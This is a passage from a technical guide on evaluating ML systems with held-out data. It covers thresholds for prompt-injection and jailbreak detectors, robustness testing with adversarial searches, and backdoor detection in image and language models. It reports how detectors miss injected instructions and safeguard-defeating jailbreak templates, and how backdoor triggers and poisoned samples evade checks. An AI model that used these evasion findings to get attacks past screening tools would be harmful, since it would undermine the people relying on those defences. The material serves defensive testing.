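Another approach is to ask people for help on the difficult cases. Ghobari and colleagues compare each altered image with its original on 13 measures of similarity, and train a simple classifier on pairs that people have labelled valid or invalid. The classifier labels the new pairs it is confident enough about, then a person labels a few of the remaining pairs and the classifier trains again. On the power-grid photographs and a public dataset, its accuracy averaged 97%. With the same amount of human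 labelling, using several measures raised accuracy by 15 percentage points over a method based on an autoencoder alone, and asking for help during the process added another 7.5.

The 97% isn't directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's 78%, because the images were different and Ghobari and colleagues' classifier was trained on human judgements of the same kind of data. Their method needs the original of each altered image, so it suits a tester who makes the alterations, but it can't check incoming e-mail.

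### Working without the training data

DAIV requires an autoencoder trained on the system's training data, which an outsider usually can't access for this purpose. The outsider can instead fit the score to part of a held-out split, and Bates and colleagues' method needs only a clean sample. This checker measures how unusual an input is compared with the held-out data. That is a reasonable substitute if the split comes from the same collection as the training data. But if the company collected the messages itself, a message that is ordinary for the company may still be unlike anything the vendor's tool was trained on.

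A held-out split is also much smaller than most training sets. MNIST has 60,000 training images, whereas the company has 500 messages for its score. The company would do better to use a simple distance and a pretrained language model than to train an autoencoder. If the score is poor, the company will miss attacks, but the limit on false alarms will still hold.

The company could also set its threshold as Dola and colleagues did, using its 200 malicious messages as the anomaly set, but this would tie the threshold to those particular attacks. Suppose every harmless message scores below 10 and every known attack scores above 30. Any threshold between 10 and 30 then has a perfect F-measure, so the F-measure doesn't help choose between 12 and 28, even though a new kind of attack that scores 20 would be caught at 12 and missed at 28. The F-measure also depends on how many anomalies the company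 includes. If half the examples are attacks, missed attacks count for much more than they would in real mail, where false alarms are the bigger burden.

Riccio and Tonella's results illustrate the dependence on the anomaly set. SelfOracle, which doesn't use one, accepted 99% of DeepXplore's house numbers. DAIV accepted 51% of the same images and placed the rest closer to CIFAR-10, its anomaly set. The two autoencoders also differed, so the anomaly set may not explain the whole gap. For ImageNet, the anomalies were celebrity faces, and DAIV's scores for them overlapped so much with its scores for ordinary photographs that no threshold separated the two well.

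The company doesn't need any attacks to control false alarms with a conformal threshold, so it can keep all 200 malicious messages to measure how many attacks the checker catches.

### Whether thresholds hold on new data

A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while new inputs resemble the held-out ones. Two studies from 2026 tested this for detectors that protect language models, and in both the rate often rose well above its target.

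Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, examined three publicly released detectors of prompt injection, the kind of hidden instruction that the company's tool is meant to catch. Biswas also tested a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by asking it whether each input contained an injection. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless prompts and then applied it unchanged to other harmless inputs. These were prompts from a jailbreak dataset, e-mails and tables, and prompts that deliberately include words typical of attacks. The detectors flagged the following shares:

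| Detector | Original prompts | Jailbreak dataset | E-mails and tables | Attack-like words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Biswas chose the thresholds to make the first column 1%. About four prompts determine each threshold, so it is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely put the true rate above 3%. The last column comes from a deliberately hard test, so it doesn't estimate the rate on ordinary traffic.

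The three released detectors also missed 53% to 84% of the attacks in the original dataset. They missed 69% to 97% of the attacks that were hidden in documents and meant to change the form of the model's answer, for example by having it reply in code or in another language. They missed only 1% to 14% of jailbreak prompts.

Some of these failures are due to the threshold and others to the scores. On the hidden instructions, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42, so it ranked attacks slightly below harmless documents and moving the threshold wouldn't fix it. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.91 but missed 80.5% of the attacks, while flagging only 0.1% of harmless documents. Biswas concludes that only its threshold was wrong. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but we can't determine from the AUC how many it would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate.

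Biswas also emphasises that the detectors classified the missed attacks as harmless with near certainty, giving them an average attack probability of at most 1%. For the three released detectors, this is mostly because the thresholds are low, between 0.004 and 0.028. The detectors miss only attacks that score below the threshold, so every missed attack has a low score.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors, most of which use a language model's internal activations or gradients, on each of four language models. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured that rate on prompts from real users.

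Depending on the language model, the detector MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real conversations. On WildChat, another such set, the rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. The small sample wasn't the main cause, since MTK produced fewer false alarms when its threshold came from equally small samples of ToxicChat.

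MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, and 300 of the harmless ones also come from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact repeats from the calibration set, but Dolly prompts still received lower scores than real users' prompts. The threshold therefore kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5% on other Dolly prompts but was too low for real users' prompts.

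Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought MTK's false-positive rate there down to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on the language model Llama-2, average detection over twelve families of attacks fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original performance had therefore depended on excess false alarms. One of these families, SAA, wraps a harmful request in a template and adds a string of characters designed to defeat the model's safeguards. MTK ranked SAA prompts well on Llama-2, with an AUC of 0.94, but caught only 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, compared with all of them at 7.6%.

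The company should therefore set its threshold on recent mail, but recent mail may contain attacks that nobody has noticed. If ten of the 999 calibration messages are attacks and they have the ten highest scores, the checker will flag a new message at 1% only if it scores higher than at least one of them. Someone should first read the highest-scoring messages and remove only the attacks. Removing harmless messages because they look odd would lower the threshold and bring back the false alarms.

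### Adding known attacks to the checker

When a detector misses a known attack, an obvious remedy is to add examples of that attack to the data that define the detector's score. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK by replacing 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts. They reset the threshold each time to keep the false-positive rate near 5%.

On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Vicuna, SAA detection also reached 100%, and the average for the others fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. On Mistral, the change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same number of references with ordinary malicious prompts lowered Mistral's average for the other families much less, to 41.7%.

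Even the random choice of references can change the detection rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the references, MTK's detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. A tester who adds known attacks to a checker should therefore repeat the test with several random selections and report detection separately for the attack families that were not added.

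## Measuring robustness by altering held-out inputs

To measure robustness, a tester scores the system on held-out inputs before and after altering them in ways that shouldn't change the right answer:

1. Run the system on the unaltered inputs and record each answer.
2. Alter every input in a stated way, and note the kind and strength of the alteration.
3. Discard altered inputs that are no longer valid, ideally before seeing how the system answers them.
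4. Run the system on the altered inputs that remain.
5. Report the accuracy before alteration, the accuracy after it and the gap between them, all for the same inputs.

Some systems answer the same input differently from one run to the next. For these systems, the tester should run the unaltered inputs twice to see how many answers change between runs.

### A worked example

Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 held-out inputs right before alteration and 630 right afterwards. Its clean accuracy is 90%, its robust accuracy is 63%, and the robustness gap is 27 points. The tester looks at the 370 apparent failures and finds that 100 are invalid, because the alteration hid the object or changed the right answer. Removing them leaves 900 valid inputs, of which the system gets 630 right, so its robust accuracy is 70%.

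The tester also has to recalculate clean accuracy on those 900 inputs, because the old figure of 90% includes the 100 discarded ones. Accuracy on the altered inputs is 630 out of 900, or 70%. If the system was right about the originals of all 100 discarded inputs, its clean accuracy on the rest is 800 out of 900, or 88.9%, and the gap is 18.9 points. If it was wrong about all 100, its clean accuracy on the rest is 100% and the gap is 30 points. Subtracting 70% from the old 90% would give 20 points in both cases.

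Checking only the failures biases the result upwards. Suppose 50 of the 630 successes were also invalid and the system happened to give the original answer. Without them, robust accuracy is 580 out of 850, or 68.2%.

The gap can also hide changes that cancel out. An alteration that turns 290 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right also produces a gap of 27 points. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) therefore counts "flips", cases where a language model solves the original problem but not the altered one. It uses 677 pairs of maths problems in which the second version changes the characters' names or rewrites "60%" as "60 percent".

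### Average-case and worst-case tests

An average-case test applies alterations chosen without regard to the system, such as noise, blur, paraphrase or a change of format. A worst-case test looks for the alteration of each input that will make this particular system fail. Let right(x, y) be 1 if the system's answer to x is y, and 0 otherwise. For n inputs xᵢ with right answers yᵢ, and k alterations c:

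average-case accuracy = (1/nk) × Σᵢ Σ_c right(c(xᵢ), yᵢ)

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over x′ in Δ(xᵢ) of right(x′, yᵢ)

Δ(xᵢ) is the set of versions of xᵢ that the tester allows. The minimum is 1 only if the system is right about all of them.

Suppose the company's screening tool catches 100 out of 100 attacks. The company then rewords each attack in five ways, and each way makes the tool miss a different ten attacks. Average-case accuracy is 90%, but worst-case accuracy over the five rewordings is 50%, because 50 attacks get through in at least one version. If every rewording made the tool miss the same ten attacks, both figures would be 90%.

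The average is the better guide to accidental changes, such as typing errors. It gives every alteration equal weight, so a tester who knows that blur is common and fog is rare should give blur more weight. The worst case matters more when an attacker can keep trying. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose a measure between the two, which requires the system to be right under most alterations, not all. If "most" means at least four out of five, the tool scores 100%.

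### Searching for the worst case

The company can try all five rewordings, but usually there are far too many allowed versions to test each one. For images, a common limit lets every pixel change by up to 8/255 of its range. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers, that computing exact worst-case accuracy is generally intractable, so testers search for damaging alterations instead.

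One valid altered version that the system gets wrong is enough to show that the system isn't robust on that input. A search that finds no such version doesn't prove that the system is robust, because it may have missed one. If a search leaves the system right on 630 of 1,000 inputs, its worst-case accuracy on the 1,000 inputs is therefore at most 63%. Further searching might lower that limit, for example to 50%, but can't raise it.

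Verification methods instead try to prove that no damaging alteration exists within the limit. The share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that these methods need much more computation than searches do. According to Croce and colleagues, the bound is also often far too low, especially if the developer didn't train the system for verification.

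A better search gives an upper bound closer to the true value. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a comparison of 102 of these searches, which researchers call attacks. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best results that any of them achieved. The attack APGD scored 90.9% when run from one software library and 26% when run from another, so a tester who used the second library would overestimate the system's robustness.

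One safeguard is to use several kinds of search. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, which runs four searches in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier ones failed to cause an error. Another is to plot robust accuracy against the size of the limit. If accuracy stays high even when the limit allows the search to erase the image, the search isn't working.

A tester who sees only the system's labels can't use gradients to guide the search, so the bound on robust accuracy is likely to be looser. Croce and colleagues found that testers still tended to overestimate robust accuracy when they used a leading attack designed for label-only access.

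### Invalid inputs among the failures

Worst-case searches tend to produce invalid inputs, because one way to make the system's answer wrong is to change what the image shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined this on CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 small photographs. AutoAttack reduced their best classifier's accuracy from 93.68% on the original images to 73.71%. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that the classifier got wrong.

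The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, including some that clearly showed an object of a different class. Removing all 727 raised robust accuracy to 79.49%. The correction is rough because there were so few raters and the researchers didn't check the 7,371 images that the classifier got right. Any invalid images among those would bring the corrected figure down.

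Ordinary edits can also cause failures that aren't the system's fault. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tests reading comprehension on passages with naturally occurring edits. Human annotators found that 86% of 210 apparent failures were valid, so about one in seven was not.

Invalid inputs can be rare overall and still account for many of the failures. If 2% of the altered inputs are invalid and the system gets them all wrong after getting the originals right, they account for a third of a six-point gap in accuracy. So it's better to check a sample drawn from all the altered inputs, and to hide the system's results from the checkers. In *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade mathematical reasoning, three annotators reviewed 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of alteration or the models' scores.

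Automatic checks (see "Using held-out data to decide which inputs are valid") take less work but are less reliable. *SPARTA* (2025) searches for paraphrased instructions that make an image-analysis system fail. A manual review of 310 pairs of original and altered instructions found that the paper's automatic checker's main weakness was accepting changes that weren't true paraphrases.

*DecisionRobust* (2026) uses both kinds of check. For ordinary text alterations, two other language models must each get the right answer from the altered input. People then review every text edit and reject any that changes a fact, quantity or intention, even if both models answer correctly. The first check probably also removes some valid inputs that language models generally find hard, which would make the systems under test look more robust than they are.

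### Comparing systems with different clean accuracies

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici define residual robustness as accuracy on data like the training data minus accuracy on changed data. This is the same as the robustness gap, so a higher value means a less robust system. They chose it because industry usually measures robustness this way, and they warn that it compares systems fairly only when their clean accuracy is similar.

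Suppose altering the held-out inputs lowers system A's accuracy from 90% to 63% and system B's from 60% to 40%. A keeps 70% of its original accuracy and B keeps 67%, so A is slightly more robust by that ratio. A also gets far more altered inputs right, so it is better for nearly any practical purpose. Comparing only the drop in points would favour B, which loses 20 points to A's 27.

The same problem affects ImageNet-C, the best-known test of robustness to image corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich created it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) by applying 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. For each corruption, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network.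 The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage.

AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition, and the newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Much of this improvement came from higher accuracy on clean images, where ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, their results suggested that robustness had declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

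A tester without labels can still count how often a small alteration to an input changes the system's answer. But consistency isn't a substitute for accuracy, since a screening tool that calls every message harmless never changes its answer.

### Whether one corruption can stand in for another

An average over 15 corruptions can be misleading if several of them test almost the same thing. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed an overlapping score that estimates whether robustness to one corruption implies robustness to another.

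To compare noise and blur, they train three copies of the same network: one on clean images, one with noisy images added, and one with blurred images added. They then calculate the share of its clean accuracy that each copy keeps under each corruption. Suppose that on blurred images the clean-trained copy keeps 50% of its clean accuracy, the noise-trained copy 65% and the blur-trained copy 80%. Training on noise gains 15 points and training on blur gains 30, a ratio of 0.5. If the corresponding ratio for noisy images is 0.3, the overlapping score is the average of the two, 0.4. The score is 1 when the two corruptions are identical, and they set negative averages to 0.

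ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and noise also overlapped with blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. These corruptions therefore influence the average more than others, such as changes in brightness.

Laugros and colleagues also found two simple corruptions that didn't overlap with any of the 15. "Border" paints a frame of a single random shade around the edge of the image, and "obstruction" covers a random square in the same way. They tested both on a standard ResNet-50 and on four versions that other researchers had trained to do better on ImageNet-C. The scores below are errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better:

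| Model | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other ImageNet-C corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT3x3 | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

SIN+IN, ANT3x3, DeepAugment and AugMix all did better than the standard network on ImageNet-C. On the two new corruptions, border and obstruction, the first three did worse than the standard network, while AugMix was slightly better on border and no different on obstruction. DeepAugment did worst of the five networks on obstruction, so it would have been a poor choice for a buyer who needed to recognize partly covered objects and relied on its ImageNet-C score.

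An outsider can't compute overlapping scores for a finished system, because this requires training new ones. Published scores can still help in choosing alterations. In their paper on natural shifts, Laugros and colleagues used the scores to sort 40 corruptions into six categories, then measured how much each corruption lowered the accuracy of 21 models. The correlation between two corruptions' effects averaged 0.67 within a category and 0.10 between categories.

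They also measured how robustness to sets of six corruptions correlated with robustness to five collections of naturally different images, such as sketches and objects at odd angles. The mean correlation was slightly higher when the six corruptions came from all six categories (0.72) than when they came from only two (0.67).

### Corruption tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ImageNet-C, often with additions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) combines it with 10 newer corruptions, 12 others based on three-dimensional scenes, and a version that applies the original 15 corruptions to a more recently collected set of images.

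Two results on ImageNet-C may not be comparable because researchers choose different severity levels. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only level 5, the most severe. *SwordBench* (2026) excludes that level because the corruption often hides the object.

A more basic problem is that the corruptions are no longer new to many systems. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections gathered from the web already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. A high ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect practice with these corruptions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. They designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of other pictures.

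The distortions were severe, so Li and colleagues checked whether the images could still be classified. They trained one model further on images distorted in the same ways, and its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. The images therefore still contained useful information, although the model may have relied on cues that people don't use. They also tested 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best participant on most distortions.

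For language models, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in existing benchmarks. Reviewers, mostly a language model, judged that 99.8% of the altered questions they sampled kept all the crucial information, so invalid questions can explain very little of the drops. The table shows selected results in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

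| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the drop caused by the most damaging alteration of that type on each benchmark. This is higher than the average drop across the alterations, but it isn't a worst-case result, because Romanou and colleagues didn't choose the most damaging alteration separately for each question. Paraphrasing may have had little effect on most models partly because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. A single alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, so a buyer who compares close scores on unaltered questions could easily choose the model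 that does worse on questions with typos.

### Kinds of input that the split doesn't contain

Altered inputs still resemble the ones they came from. Misspelling and translating the company's 200 malicious e-mails only produces more e-mails, so it can't add the kinds of attack that the split lacks. A worst-case search has the same limitation because it tries only the allowed changes to those 200 messages.

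The firm that adds snow to Korean photographs of power lines can measure how snow affects its system's performance. If Canadian equipment looks different, the firm also needs photographs from Canada.

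## Searching for backdoors with a small clean sample

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a system during training. When an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the system gives the answer the attacker chose. The trigger might be a faint pattern in an image or a common phrase in a message. For example, if an attacker contributed to the data the vendor used to train the screening tool, the tool might have learned to label any message containing a certain phrase as harmless. It would still catch ordinary attacks, but the attacker could get any message past it by including the phrase.

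The company can't discover this by measuring accuracy on messages that don't contain the phrase, and misspelling or translating those messages is very unlikely to produce the phrase. For *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) trained 25 image classifiers on clean data and 75 with backdoors. Average accuracy on clean test images was 91.5% without a backdoor and 91.2% to 91.3% with one, although the triggers worked 97% to 99% of the time. A buyer with a single classifier and no clean version to compare it with couldn't notice a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

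### The smallest change that moves a whole class

A tiny change is often enough to make a classifier mistake one car for a truck. Making it mistake nearly every car for a truck by adding the same change to each image normally takes a much larger one. A backdoor with a faint trigger is an exception, because the trigger itself is a small change that works on nearly every image. Xiang and colleagues search for such a change using the classifier and a few clean images of each class:

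1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as car and truck, and take the clean images of cars.
2. Start with a blank pattern. Add the same pattern to every image, and keep adjusting it in the direction that most raises the classifier's average probability for "truck".
3. Stop when the classifier labels at least 80% of the images as trucks, and record the size of the pattern (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes).
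4. Repeat this for every ordered pair of classes. With ten classes there are 90.
5. Test whether the smallest pattern is abnormally small compared with the others.

For the last step, they take the reciprocal of each size, so that a small pattern gives a large value. They assume that a backdoor has only one target class, so it can affect at most nine of the 90 pairs. They set aside the nine largest values and fit a Gamma distribution to the other 81, allowing for the fact that these are the lowest ones. Let G(r) be the probability, under the fitted distribution, that an ordinary pair has a value of at most r. For K classes and a largest observed value of r_max:

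p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

The p-value p is the chance that the largest of 90 ordinary values would be at least r_max. If one ordinary pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching r_max, p would be 1 − 0.999^90, or about 8.6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, p would be about 0.9%, and the method would report a backdoor, along with the pair of classes and an estimate of the trigger.

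When Xiang and colleagues fitted the distribution to all 90 values instead of setting aside the nine largest, the detection rate fell from 92–100% to 44–52%, because the backdoor's own values made large values look ordinary.

### How many clean images the search needs

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 100 clean images per class. It detected 23 of 25 backdoored classifiers in each of two groups where the attacker had targeted images of one class, and all 25 in a group where the attacker had targeted images of nine classes. It raised no false alarms on 25 clean classifiers, but with such a small sample, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 11%.

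They then varied the sample from 5 to 100 images per class, using 25 classifiers whose backdoors were all triggered by changing four pixels. With 10 images per class, the method detected more than 80% of the backdoors, and the rate levelled off above 25 images per class. The training set had 5,000 images per class, so the tester needs less than 1% as many. The minimum is uncertain, since a detection rate of 80% measured on 25 classifiers has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Very small samples probably do worse because a modest pattern can push five images of almost any class into another class, which makes the backdoored pair of classes stand out less.

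The method also depends on the number of classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,000 ordered pairs to search. The company's screening tool has too few, because two labels give only two pairs. After setting one aside, the company would have a single value left, which is not enough to establish what is normal.

Triggers that are visible objects, such as glasses on a face, can require a larger change than ordinary pairs of classes do, so Xiang and colleagues developed a separate method for them. They also warn that two very similar-looking classes may need only a small change and cause a false alarm.

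### What other methods ask of the tester

Neural Cleanse, a search method published in 2019, assumes that the trigger works on every class except the target. Xiang and colleagues found that its standard version detected all 25 backdoors when this assumption held. When the attacker had designed the trigger to work on only one class, the method detected 36% of the four-pixel triggers and 16% of the faint image-wide ones. It also wrongly flagged 16% of clean classifiers.

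In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) test for a backdoor without searching every pair of classes. They find a change that fools the classifier on one clean image, add it to the other images, and repeat this for each image in the sample. Such changes rarely carry over to other images in a clean classifier, but often do in a backdoored one, where they tend to push images into the attacker's target class. Huster and Ekwedike therefore measure how often the changes move images into whichever new class is most common. For small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the figure was 2% to 3% without a backdoor and 15% to 77% with one.

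The tester still has to decide how high a figure must be to count as suspicious, so *TOP* also requires a few models already known to be clean or backdoored. Huster and Ekwedike tested it on three rounds of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones ranged from 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the round and trigger type. When they calibrated the detector on one round and tested it on another, the AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88.

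*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that needs only the model's output labels. The test mixes three clean images in different proportions to make a grid of 10,000 new images, then maps the label the model gives each one. In most backdoored models, the areas with the three original images' labels shrink, and the attacker's target label fills much of the grid. Averaging over 20 grids requires only 60 clean images but 200,000 queries, which may be impractical if the vendor charges for each query.

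| Method | Access to the system | Clean images | Known models for calibration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Full, including gradients | 100 per class | None | 92% to 100% detected, no false alarms in 25 |
| Huster and Ekwedike | Full, including gradients | Up to 100 per class | A few | AUC 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Su and colleagues | Labels only | 60 in total | A few | AUC 0.75 to 1.00 |

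The results in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the models and backdoors were different. The last row gives the result for the better of Su and colleagues' two measures, the area covered by the original images' labels. This measure was less reliable when the attacker had altered only a small share of the training data, and one kind of backdoor made the area grow instead of shrink.

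The need for known models is a serious obstacle for a buyer with one suspect system. Su and colleagues' estimated threshold was 0.184 for CIFAR-10 and 0.040 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, so a buyer can't just reuse a threshold from another task. To set a threshold from held-out scores, as for an input checker, the buyer would need a collection of clean models instead of clean inputs.

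A detector can also fail when the type of model changes. Su and colleagues tested MM-BD, a detector that needs no clean images. Its average AUC was 0.86 on a small image network but 0.21 on a vision transformer, where it usually ranked clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Su and colleagues developed a competing method, but an unfavourable choice of settings alone can't easily explain a result so far below chance.

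### Newer backdoors and language models

The methods above date from 2019 to 2024 and were tested on images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes trigger search as "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew larger. But trigger search takes a lot of computation, and detectors that work on images often fail on text.

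Reese and colleagues also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too. A tester who finds a small change that alters the model's prediction for a whole class of inputs has therefore found a weakness, but hasn't proved that anyone planted it.

Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. An attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as a trigger, which a search for a fixed pattern would miss. Even fixed phrases are hard to search for. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM* that a model may have a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token phrases. The tester also can't adjust a word gradually, the way they can adjust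 a pixel's value.

Ordinary words can also look like triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a negative product review pushes a model towards the label "positive", but this is normal behaviour. *CSO-LLM* compares two copies of a small language model that label film reviews, one clean and one with a backdoor. The clean copy labelled 92% of ordinary reviews correctly and the backdoored copy 90.9%, although the trigger phrase worked every time.

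Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed the backdoored model from "negative" to "positive". "Effective" came first, while "seriously", a word from the trigger, came 830th. Comparing the strongest token for each label didn't reveal the backdoor either, because the difference between the two labels was larger in the clean model.

They then penalised tokens that change the model's internal activations in the same direction as genuine positive reviews do. This moved "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th. To work out that direction, the tester needs access to the activations and a small set of clean, labelled reviews.

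*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier searches on language models and finds that none had been shown to recover the real trigger. Most also required models already known to be clean or backdoored. Li and colleagues report that their full method needs no such models, and that it detects backdoors well and recovers triggers accurately on several classification tasks. The method applies only to language models that choose from a fixed set of one-token answers. If the vendor gave the company enough access, the company could use the method on a screening tool that answers "harmless" or "malicious", but not on the assistant that the tool protects.

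### When the clean sample isn't clean

All the methods above that use a sample assume that it contains no triggers. This assumption is least safe when the sample is a held-out split of the vendor's own collection. If the attacker altered examples before the vendor split the collection, some of the altered examples will be in the held-out part.

The company's 2,000 messages labeled harmless might include attacks that contain the trigger phrase. When the tool let these attacks through, the company would count its answers as correct. An input checker built from the same messages could also learn to accept these attacks.

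Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how contamination affects five defences that rely on a clean sample:

| Defence | Purpose | Altered examples in the sample | Result with a clean sample | Result with contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Find altered examples | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.1% found |
| MNTD | Find backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
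| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Trigger works 12.6% of the time | Trigger works 81.8% of the time |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Trigger works 18.8% of the time | Trigger works 62.7% of the time |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a dramatic decline with less than 1% contamination, but only I-BAU's sample had so little. Contamination in the others ranged from 1% to 20%.

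The results may not apply to trigger searches like the one by Xiang and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues tested only one of the five, MNTD, as a detector of backdoored models, and it works by training hundreds of example models on the sample. In the attacks Xiang and colleagues studied, the altered images have the target class's label. A search for a change that turns cars into trucks starts from images labelled as cars, so it wouldn't include altered cars labelled as trucks. Contamination might therefore do less harm to this kind of search, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test it.

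Huster and Ekwedike assume that the tester can inspect the sample to confirm it is clean. Zeng and colleagues tested how well people do this by giving 48 professional data labellers sets of 1,000 small photographs, of which 100 were poisoned. The labellers missed about 8% of poisoned images when only the label was wrong, 11% when both the image and the label had been changed, and more than 86% when the image had been subtly altered but its label still fitted. They also wrongly rejected about 9% of clean images.

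Suppose a tester discards every image that a labeller rejects. If the labeller misses 11% of the poisoned images, about 11 of the remaining 830 images are poisoned. That is 1.3%, more than the 0.8% that made I-BAU fail. If the labeller misses 86%, about 9.5% of the remaining images are poisoned, hardly better than the original 10%.

Existing automatic filters weren't reliable either. Zeng and colleagues tried five, and each sometimes produced a more contaminated sample than random selection would. Their own method, META-SIFT, tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. Its samples of 1,000 images contained no poisoned examples in any of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. But it selected them from a training set of 50,000, so this doesn't show that it would work for an outsider with only a few hundred images.

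A safer approach is to collect the sample from a source the attacker couldn't have influenced. Xiang and colleagues give the example of two separate databases of dog breeds, where the developer trains on one and the tester uses the other. They also suggest that if the new images have no labels, the tester can sort them by the classifier's own predictions, as long as its error rate is low.

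## Checking whether the system has already seen the held-out data

The vendor says it kept the company's 2,200 messages out of training. The company can check this in three ways, listed from strongest evidence to weakest: look at records of where the training data came from, search the data itself if the vendor has published it, or look for signs in the tool's behaviour that it has seen the messages. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods that rely on behaviour in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* and concluded that they can't yet replace open records of the training data.

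### Records of where the data came from

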